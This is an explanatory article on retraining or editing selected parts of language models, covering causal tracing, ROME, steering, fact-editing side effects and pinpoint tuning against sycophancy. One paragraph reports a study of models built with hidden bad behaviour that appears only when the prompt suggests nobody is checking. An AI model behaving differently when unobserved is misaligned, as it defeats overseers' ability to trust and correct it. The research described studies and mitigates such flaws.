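# Side effects of retraining or editing selected parts of a language model for safety

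## How parts of a language model are found and changed

A localized intervention changes selected parts of a language model to alter one behaviour, while keeping every other part fixed. It is an alternative to whole-model fine-tuning, the usual remedy when a model flatters its users or helps with something dangerous. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of better behaviour. This can change any of the model's billions of weights (the numbers set by training), and it often damages abilities the developers didn't mean to change. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, can often find the parts that drive a particular behaviour, and they hope that changing only those parts will leave everything else as it was.

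A component is any part of a model that a researcher can change separately, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a single weight, or a direction in the space of the model's activations. Localization means finding the components that cause a given behaviour. The intended behaviour is the one a researcher wants to change, and efficacy is how much that behaviour changes. A side effect, or spillover, is a change in any other behaviour, good or bad.

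### The parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much interpretability work relies on. In this description, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it.

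Each layer adds to the stream x twice, once from a block of attention heads and once from a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

An attention head moves information between tokens. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and the others determine what it copies from them. The MLP processes each token separately, using neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The neuron fires more strongly the better the stream matches the first vector, and it adds the second vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires.

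A direction is another kind of component, and it need not correspond to any single neuron or weight. The numbers in the stream at a given moment are called activations, and together they form a vector in a space of thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions in that space. Under this hypothesis, the dot product h·v measures how strongly a concept is present, where h is the activation vector and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length one. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rely on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work. They do not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept or layer.

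### Finding components

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used a method called path patching to look for the attention heads behind one kind of sycophancy, in which a model that has answered correctly apologizes as soon as the user expresses doubt. They ran the model on a prompt with a challenge in it ("I don't think that is true, are you sure?") and on a near-twin in which the user agrees, and stored the output of every head in both runs. Then they ran the challenge prompt again with one head's output replaced by its value from the twin, and all the other heads held at their original values. If the model now leaned less towards "Apologies" and more towards "Yes, I'm sure", that head had been contributing to the apology. They measured the lean as

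F = y(apology) / (y(apology) + y(standing firm))

where y is the model's score for the opening word of each reply. A head's importance is the relative change in F, averaged over many pairs of prompts. Path patching grew out of a simpler procedure, activation patching, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains as its basis.

Patching gives evidence of cause because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Ablation also gives evidence of cause, by switching a component off and recording what the model loses. Chen and colleagues checked their ranking by ablation, replacing the outputs of the top heads with averages over the twin prompts. Averages are safer than zeros here. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and noise can push a model away from its normal activations, so the damage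 may come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the component.

The cheaper methods give only correlation. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, for instance whether a statement is true, from stored activations. High accuracy means that the information is there to be read, but the model itself may make no use of it. A difference of means takes the average activation over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that bring out its opposite:

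v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

The difference of means gives a direction that can be used directly, but the direction also reflects anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as topic or tone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as large as the number of dimensions. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers then pick the features that are more active when the behaviour occurs, but this is also a correlation. A probe, a difference of means or a feature provides causal evidence only if intervening on it changes the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the light methods to screen candidates and interventions to confirm them.

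Causal evidence has limits. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) stress that localization finds which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, not what those parts compute, and that a result on one dataset may not hold on another. They also tested a well-known minimal explanation of how a small transformer continues a repeated phrase, in which two attention heads work together. In a two-layer model, the paths in that explanation accounted for 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding more paths raised the figure to 48.6%, which still left about half the effect unexplained.

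Ranking attention heads on only one dataset can miss side effects of changing them. For example, a ranking based on sycophancy prompts does not measure what the same heads do for arithmetic.

### Changing components

Masked-gradient training is ordinary training in which only the chosen weights may move:

θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

Here θ stands for all the weights, Δθ is the update, M is a mask with a one for each chosen weight and a zero for each frozen one, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Pinpoint tuning chooses the weights of components that localization has tied to the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced sycophancy at least as well as whole-model fine-tuning, with less harm to other abilities. Zhang and colleagues choose Δθ by minimizing a loss with two terms, one that rewards the intended change and one that penalizes departures from the original model on a separate set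 of data.

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. In its commonest form it adds a vector at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the addition, and a negative α reverses its direction. Stopping the addition restores the original model. Ostermann and colleagues call this property reversibility, and fine-tuning lacks it.

Instead of adding a direction, a researcher can project it out. For v of length one,

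h′ = h − (h·v)v

Projection removes the activation's component along v for any input. The size of the change depends on the input, and an activation that already has no component along v does not change. Projection is a form of ablation, like setting the output of a head or neuron to zero or to its average.

Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge or a chosen behaviour from a model. A typical procedure uses two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. Training makes the model worse on the forget set, for instance by raising its prediction error there, while a second loss term keeps its outputs on the retain set close to what they were before. Unlearning is also a localized intervention when a mask confines the update to certain layers or neurons.

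Zhang and colleagues compare methods and rate the side effects of localized training as low and those of steering and ablation as moderate. The ratings summarize many separate studies, and the low rating for localized training depends on accurate localization. Also, any loss term that preserves old behaviour protects only the behaviour that someone thought to include in the data.

### Why other behaviours move too

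Components usually serve more than one function. Networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. The pressure to share dimensions is considerable. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream.

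A single attention head can also serve several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a four-layer transformer in which one head does different things in different contexts, and argues that ablating such a head would disrupt unrelated functions together. In translation models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies "general-purpose" heads that help with several distinct relations between words. Conversely, about a quarter of the attention units extracted in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) were spread across several heads. Deleting one head may therefore remove pieces of several functions and still leave part of the intended one in place.

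The residual stream adds a second route for side effects, because whatever a changed component writes is available to every later layer. Elhage and colleagues calculate the strength of such a connection by multiplying the matrix through which the earlier layer writes by the matrix through which the later layer reads. The product is zero only if the two layers use separate parts of the residual stream. Later layers can be affected even when their weights are frozen, because their inputs change.

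A two-dimensional example shows how steering one behaviour can change another. Let behaviour A have the direction a = (1, 0) and behaviour B the direction b = (0.5, 0.87). Both have length one, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Suppose the dot product of the model's activations with each direction measures how strongly the model shows that behaviour. Steering one unit along a raises A by a·a = 1, but it also raises B by a·b = cos 60° = 0.5, even though only A was targeted. If the angle were 120 degrees, B would fall by 0.5, and at 90 degrees it would not change.

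Projection has the same problem. If an activation equals b, B measures 1. Projecting out a leaves (0, 0.87), for which B measures 0.75, so removing A also removes a quarter of B.

In this small case there is a remedy. One can steer along the part of a that is perpendicular to b, namely a − 0.5b. Then B stays where it was, and A rises by 0.75 instead of 1. But with more features than dimensions, no feature direction can be perpendicular to all the others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a bound on how far an intervention's result can stray from a perfectly isolated one. When the intervention moves feature j by an amount δ, its contribution to the bound is proportional to

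δ² × Σ (fₖ·fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over every other feature k. In the example the sum has one term, 0.25. They also quote a general lower limit on overlap, the Welch bound. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions and sixteen times as many features, it implies a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least 1.5%. That is tiny for any one feature, but there are some 65,000 of them.

Real dictionaries of features do not approach this limit unless they are trained to. Working with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, Miller and colleagues found that features overlapped most when they trained the dictionary without penalizing overlap. After adding the penalty and fine-tuning the model around the new dictionary, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model worked through the same word problem with "Aquaman" in place of "Mike" and still reached the right answer,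 624. Its accuracy on mathematics did not fall. This required retraining both the dictionary and the model, and the evidence comes only from mathematical word problems.

The dot product in the example is a crude stand-in for a behaviour. Later layers transform the change non-linearly, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that similarity between directions poorly predicts measured side effects.

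### Size and predictability

Discussions of side effects often conflate two questions. The first is whether a localized intervention changes other behaviours less than whole-model fine-tuning does, for the same change in the intended behaviour. The second is whether someone can predict, before intervening, which behaviours will change, in which direction and by how much, and whether this is easier when the change is localized.

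The size of a side effect doesn't determine how predictable it is. An intervention that reliably lowers arithmetic scores by ten points has a large side effect, but a developer can plan for it or decide not to use the intervention. Another intervention might leave every standard benchmark within a point of its old score but unexpectedly weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. The second case is probably worse for safety, and a low average side effect would not reveal it.

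The number of weights changed is a bad guide to how much an edit affects a model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied individual weights that earlier researchers had traced from abnormally large activations. Setting just one of these weights to zero in Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion, cut the model's accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen only because they were large, with no measurable effect.

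Updating only the 100 most important weights in the smaller model OLMo-1B also hurt performance, lowering accuracy from 60.65% to 25.30%. Updating 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised it from 60.65% to 64.18%. The random comparison comes from a single run, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that the most important components are the right ones to retrain.

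The number of trained parameters can also mislead because training a few parameters can alter a great many weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% while training only 13 numbers. The layers share those numbers, and each number scales a fixed pattern that the method adds to the weight matrices.

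The effect of a small update also depends on what the model already tends to do. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models, each with a hidden bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt suggested that nobody was checking. They then trained a random 5% of the parameters on open examples of bad behaviour. In four of the five models, this brought out the hidden behaviour almost as fully as training all the parameters did, if the examples matched it. Examples of other behaviours had much less effect. This was an intended change rather than a side effect, since the examples displayed the behaviour openly, but it suggests that the same small update could be harmless in one model and far-reaching in another.

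Behaviour need not change in proportion to the intervention, which makes forecasting harder. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked critical neurons one after another in a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron masked, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. The researchers had searched for the most damaging neurons, so an ordinary intervention would rarely hit all three, but a forecast based on the first two steps would have missed the collapse at the third.

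## Editing facts: does knowing where something is stored say where to change it?

Fact editing changes a single fact in a trained model, such as making it place the Louvre in Rome. Researchers usually test a method by inserting false facts, because the model is unlikely to have learned them already. Fact editing was an early direct test of the idea behind localized interventions, which is that finding where a model stores something shows where to change it.

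### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" hides the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token and one layer. The tracing effect is the probability that comes back:

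effect = P(Seattle, noise with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject.

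They then built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix W in one MLP. ROME treats W as a lookup table. A key vector k stands for the subject, and Wk is the value the table returns. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that it returns v for k:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse weakens the update along directions common among those keys. As a side effect, the output for another subject with key k′ moves by (v − Wk) times kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k, which is zero only if the two keys have no overlap when weighted by C⁻¹. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

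To check where tracing had located facts, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer. Edits to the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, and tracing effects were also strongest there. But both results were averages over many facts.

### Edit success against tracing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it separately at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

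rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing finds the right place to edit, the score should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

A regression supported the same conclusion. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%, and there was little variation left for tracing to explain.

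The other experiments partly answer that objection. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, returning the model to the answer it had given when noise hid the subject, and making it give the true answer to a noised prompt. They ran every task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning. In some combinations, the choice of layer left much of the variance unexplained. When ROME returned the model to its noised answer, for example, layer choice explained only 29.4% of the variance, yet tracing added only 1.5 points. Tracing added the most, 3.2 points, on the noised-prompt task, which they had designed to resemble tracing. For erasure, the task most like removing an unwanted behaviour, it added at most 0.3 points.

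To test whether facts are too spread out for any one layer to matter, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects fell in only a few layers. The result was the same. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream, so a fact stored in one place may still be editable from many others. Tracing didn't help with the choice of layer, but it did help with the choice of token. It had picked out the last token of the subject's name, which is where ROME works best on average.

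The paper lists several limits. Its prompts were short English statements of simple relations, it tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and its methods worked on whole layers. Results for larger models or other kinds of knowledge could differ.

Later evidence is mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, which is a problem for a method that edits a single layer. By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at layers with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other. These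 comparisons use averages, as Meng and colleagues did, so they don't contradict the fact-by-fact result. Tracing may be a fair guide to which layers to edit in some models, but identifying those models still requires trying the edits.

### What locality tests miss

Researchers score fact edits on efficacy, generalization and locality. Efficacy is whether the model now gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and generalization is whether it also does so for paraphrases. Locality, also called specificity, measures side effects by testing whether facts that should stay the same do. CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements built by Meng and colleagues, tests locality on neighbouring facts. If an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, for example, the test prompts would be about other sights in Paris. The score is the share of prompts for which "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome". ROME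 scored 75.4% on GPT-2 XL, against 78.1% for the unedited model, so by this measure it had almost no side effects.

Location was also a poor guide to this score. For ROME's standard edits in GPT-J, the edited layer and the tracing effect, which indicates where a fact is stored, together explained only 1.5% of the variance in how much the edits affected neighbouring facts. But the test may be too coarse to reveal a pattern.

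Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, showed how much an edit can affect other facts. They put the edited statement in front of each test prompt, so that a question about another sight would follow "The Louvre is in Rome." On GPT-J, ROME's score fell from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the false statement alone causes part of the drop, but the edit causes a good deal more. The ranking of methods also changed, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer, which had been no better than ROME on the old test, came first on the new one with 0.54.

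They also pointed out that comparing two answers ignores every other word. An edit that favours "Rome" can raise "Vatican" too. They proposed measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

where P(w) and P′(w) are the probabilities of next word w in the original and edited models. This catches changes to any word, but still only on prompts close to the edit. Arithmetic, translation and refusals of dangerous requests are all outside the test.

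### Choosing a layer by its side effects

If tracing doesn't identify the best layer, researchers can try every layer. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary fine-tuning, which most earlier work had treated as a weak baseline.

Part of that poor reputation came from how researchers had set up the training. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had already computed the training loss on the answer alone and added paraphrases and unrelated facts to the training data. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, this matched MEMIT on a combined score for efficacy, generalization and locality (86.5 against 85.8). They didn't try to protect general ability, and the model's writing became repetitive until they added Wikipedia text to the training data.

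Yang and colleagues found another flaw in earlier implementations, which trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved to the next without returning, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Standard fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. With 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, switching to repeated passes alone raised one method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% and another's from 3.8% to 90.5%. Training on several facts at a time, instead of one, then reduced the damage to general ability.

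To choose which part of a model to edit, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 160 parts of LLaMA-3-8B one at a time, five in each of its 32 layers, and did the same for two other models. Almost every position gave near-perfect success on the edited facts, but positions differed in how well edits carried over to paraphrases and how much general ability survived. Yang and colleagues gave priority to general ability and chose the MLP's output matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA-3-8B, the same matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains only the chosen part, which is selected by measured side effects rather than by where facts are stored.

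In place of locality, they averaged scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, question answering, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. They also compared LocFT-BF with whole-model fine-tuning in the same software. These are the average scores after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset:

| Model | Unedited | Whole-model fine-tuning | LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|
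| LLaMA-3-8B | 57.26 | 40.44 | 56.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.82 | 16.07 | 41.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.52 | 59.05 | 60.83 |

Localized training did far less damage in two of the models. Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing with either method, although whole-model training on CounterFact lowered its score to 53.53. The comparison isn't exact, because models also learned slightly more of the edits under whole-model training (98.5% against 95.1% in LLaMA-3-8B) and handled paraphrases better. That advantage seems too small to explain a 16-point gap in general ability.

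LocFT-BF also worked at much larger scales. Qwen2.5-72B was too big for a full search, so Yang and colleagues reused the position from the 7-billion-parameter version, either unchanged or at the same relative depth. After 100,000 edits, the 72-billion-parameter model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 57.6% of the time for paraphrases. Its general score fell from 64.84 to 62.54. But the training revisits all the edits together, so if new facts arrive one by one, developers have to keep the old ones and include them in each new round.

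### Damage from repeated edits

Editing methods that apply each change on top of the last can ruin a model, sometimes after just one edit. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes single ROME edits that made GPT-J very bad at predicting ordinary text and sharply worse at other tasks. According to *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), models edited with earlier locate-then-edit methods typically fall to near zero on standard language tasks within about 4,000 edits. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that successive edits to code models also harmed performance on unrelated tasks.

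AlphaEdit is an editor designed to prevent this. It collects keys for a sample of the knowledge that should survive, and confines each update to directions in which those keys have no component. The edited matrix then returns the same values for those keys as before, but knowledge outside the sample isn't protected. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that performance held up to 3,000 edits, the most in the original tests. When they continued to 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1.

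They also ran XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. LLaMA3-8B's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Editing facts can therefore change a safety behaviour, but the model was also losing its general abilities, so the drop may not be specific to refusal.

Models differ widely in how many edits they can take before losing general ability. When Yang and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3-8B kept a general score of 54.71, while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 16.31. Newer editing methods allow more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* reports no general collapse after 20,877 edits with its own method, *HiEdit* (2026) reports strong performance at 20,000, and *BetaEdit* (2026) reports preserved general ability at 10,000. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), models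 that lose more ability are those whose edited weights have drifted further, and editing remains stable after 10,000 sequential edits when these are equivalent to one large batch. This fits the success of LocFT-BF, which also learns its edits together.

Standard benchmarks can still miss damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to frozen weights. The edits left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places. But when Anand asked about unedited facts and supplied a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, which the MMLU score did not reflect either. MMLU scores did fall to chance in three of the five combinations of model and method that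 Anand tested, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

Two of Anand's results suggest that such damage is hard to predict. After MEMIT changed five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of the model's preference for a document over its own memory varied 38% less. Applied one at a time, the five layers' updates reduced this variation by about 3% in total, so a researcher who tested each layer separately would have expected almost no side effect. In Mistral-7B, reordering the same 1,000 LoRA edits changed the size of the damage more than threefold.

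### From facts to safety behaviours

Hase and colleagues' warning also applies to safety work. Changing a behaviour by editing a component doesn't show that the component was the source of the behaviour, or the best place to intervene. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness, where optimized edits at random attention heads worked about as well as edits at heads chosen with a probe. Anyone retraining a few components for safety should therefore try other components too, and compare their side effects as well as their effectiveness.

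The specific failure of causal tracing is less certain to carry over to sycophancy and refusal. In causal tracing, researchers hide the subject of a sentence and look for the parts of the model that restore one short answer. Sycophancy and refusal have no single subject to hide, and they affect whole replies to a wide range of prompts. Hase and colleagues also did not test individual attention heads or path patching, the method Chen and colleagues used for sycophancy.

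Side effects are also harder to define for a safety behaviour than for a fact. After an edit about the Louvre, researchers can easily list facts that should stay the same. It is less obvious whether a model that becomes less sycophantic should also become slower to admit a real mistake. A safety fix is also usually one round of training, so a collapse after 5,000 edits is little direct evidence about its risks, but the risk could grow if developers keep patching the same model.

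## Retraining attention heads to reduce sycophancy

Supervised pinpoint tuning changes a safety behaviour, rather than a fact, by retraining only selected attention heads. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to stop models from giving up correct answers when challenged. They also trained the whole model on the same data and tested both versions on unrelated tasks. Pinpoint tuning harmed performance on these tasks much less in most of their models, but their control experiments leave it unclear whether choosing the right heads was the reason.

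### Finding and training the heads

In the test for sycophancy, the model answers a question, is told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and is then asked for a final answer. Two scores are calculated using only the questions that the model got right at first. Confidence is the percentage of these on which it doesn't admit to a mistake, and truthfulness is the percentage on which its final answer is still correct. Llama-2-13B-Chat, an open model from Meta, scored 0.08% for confidence and 18.89% for truthfulness. It admitted to a mistake almost every time and abandoned 1,941 of its 2,393 correct answers.

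In the path-patching ranking, about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect, and the strongest one in Llama-2-13B accounted for 5.1% of the lean towards apologizing. When Chen and colleagues ablated the top heads one after another, the model's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%, and the accuracy of its final answers rose from 30% to about 40%. They did not publish the same test for randomly chosen heads, so their results don't show whether removing other heads would have reduced apologies less.

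On average, the chosen heads gave 46% of their attention to the user's challenge, compared with 15% for the remaining heads. The chosen heads gave the other 54% of their attention to the rest of the conversation, and Chen and colleagues note that several of them gather information from there. Retraining these heads could therefore change how the model answers questions even when the user hasn't challenged it.

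They retrained the top 32 heads in 7-billion-parameter models, 64 in the 13-billion model and 192 in the 70-billion one, and froze everything else, including every MLP. In Llama-2-13B this left 168 million trainable parameters out of 13 billion. To make the model more discerning rather than simply more stubborn, they used two kinds of training conversation, drawn from four question sets. In some, the assistant had answered correctly and defended its answer when challenged. In others, it had answered wrongly, and it apologized and gave the right answer.

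### Results for Llama-2-13B

All figures in this table are percentages, except for the last row.

| Measure | Original | Whole-model fine-tuning | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.08 | 61.55 | 71.92 |
| Truthfulness | 18.89 | 84.06 | 86.72 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 48.96 | 34.27 | 46.99 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 30.34 | 32.12 | 47.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33.89 | 25.32 | 35.48 |
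| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 64.24 | 60.92 | 65.33 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 23.17 | 18.29 | 20.73 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 70.68 | 68.63 | 71.91 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 52.41 | 52.36 | 52.56 |
| KL divergence from original | – | 0.0476 | 0.0026 |

Both kinds of training stopped most of the caving. Whole-model fine-tuning also lowered the model's GSM8K score by a quarter, while pinpoint tuning didn't lower it. Coding got worse under both, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the pinpoint model solved just four fewer. The MMLU score hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage to mathematics. The KL divergence, measured on 1,000 short passages of web text, was about 18 times larger for whole-model fine-tuning than for pinpoint tuning.

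Whole-model fine-tuning had a side effect that the two sycophancy scores don't measure: the accuracy of the model's first answers, before anyone challenged them, fell from 48.96% to 34.27%. The model kept most of its correct answers when challenged but had fewer of them, so its final accuracy rose by less than two points. Pinpoint tuning raised final accuracy by 17 points. This was still slightly below the accuracy of the original model's first answers, so a user who never challenged the original model would have done just as well.

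### Results for other models

Whole-model fine-tuning did even more harm elsewhere. Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA fell from 65.76% to 8.21%, while pinpoint tuning left it at 66.72%. Guessing would score about 50% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring method could parse. That is serious damage, but it may not be a loss of reasoning ability. In Llama-2-70B, whole-model fine-tuning cut the coding score from 37.80% to 8.93%, compared with 36.59% after pinpoint tuning.

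The pattern didn't hold for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Whole-model fine-tuning raised the truthfulness of Qwen-14B from 43.41% to 81.32% and lowered its GSM8K score only slightly, from 61.03% to 60.88%. Pinpoint tuning raised truthfulness further, to 86.46%, but lowered the GSM8K score slightly more, to 59.67%. It also did slightly worse than whole-model fine-tuning on GSM8K in the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions.

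Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust, but their settings allow a simpler explanation. For whole-model fine-tuning of the two smaller Qwen models, they used a learning rate (which scales the size of each training step) of 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate they used for Llama-2 and Mistral. The smaller steps may have been enough to avoid most of the damage. The KL divergence fits this explanation, since whole-model fine-tuning moved Qwen-14B by 0.0011, less than pinpoint tuning moved Llama-2-13B. However, Qwen was less sycophantic to begin with and needed less correction, and nobody ran Llama-2 at the lower rate to check.

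The remaining side effects of pinpoint tuning were small but varied in direction. GSM8K scores fell by 1.22 points in Llama-2-7B and rose by 1.59 in Llama-2-13B. Coding scores fell by 2.44 points in Llama-2-13B and rose by 6.71 in Mistral-7B, although the training data contained no code. Chen and colleagues had no explanation for the coding gains. They also made no forecasts, so their experiments provide evidence about the size of side effects but almost none about whether they can be predicted.

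### Does it matter which heads are trained?

Pinpoint tuning trains far fewer weights than whole-model fine-tuning, and those weights are specifically selected. Several control experiments on Llama-2-13B help separate the effects of these two differences. Dashes mark measurements the paper doesn't report.

| What was trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | First-answer accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
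| Whole model | 61.55 | 84.06 | 34.27 | 25.32 |
| Top 64 heads | 71.92 | 86.72 | 46.99 | 35.48 |
| Top 32 heads | 70.23 | 76.77 | 48.18 | – |
| 64 random heads (mean of five runs) | 60.11 | 74.05 | 49.49 | – |
| Whole model, with LoRA | 70.04 | 79.66 | – | 37.91 |
| Chosen heads, with LoRA | 86.33 | 86.21 | – | 36.92 |

Of the comparisons, the one with LoRA counts most against the idea that training only selected heads protects other abilities. LoRA applied to the whole network preserved mathematics and reasoning at least as well as pinpoint tuning did. Targeting selected heads did seem to make the training more effective. Restricting LoRA to the chosen heads raised confidence by 16 points and truthfulness by almost 7, with little change in the GSM8K score.

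Training random heads also improved truthfulness, by about four-fifths as much as training the top 64 heads, though results varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4.73 points. This resembles Wang and Veitch's result with random heads.

Training random heads did slightly less harm to first answers, which were right 49.49% of the time. This may be partly because it changed sycophancy less. Training the top 32 heads is a fairer comparison because it gave a similar truthfulness score, and first-answer accuracy was then 48.18%. The 1.3-point gap is small, but it goes against the idea that training the heads behind a behaviour leaves everything else unharmed. The experiments didn't test mathematics, reasoning or coding after training random heads, so they can't show that choosing the right heads reduced the side effects on those abilities.

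Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the relevant parts need to be identified first, based on a test of a method called DARE. DARE takes the fully fine-tuned model, discards a random 98.71% of its weight changes and scales up the rest to compensate. The result differs from the original model in about as many weights as the pinpoint version does, yet its GSM8K score was 26.91%, almost as low as after ordinary whole-model fine-tuning. But DARE scales up the remaining changes so that the model keeps behaving like the fully fine-tuned one, so it would probably have the same damage. The experiment is better evidence that changing few weights doesn't by itself keep side effects small.

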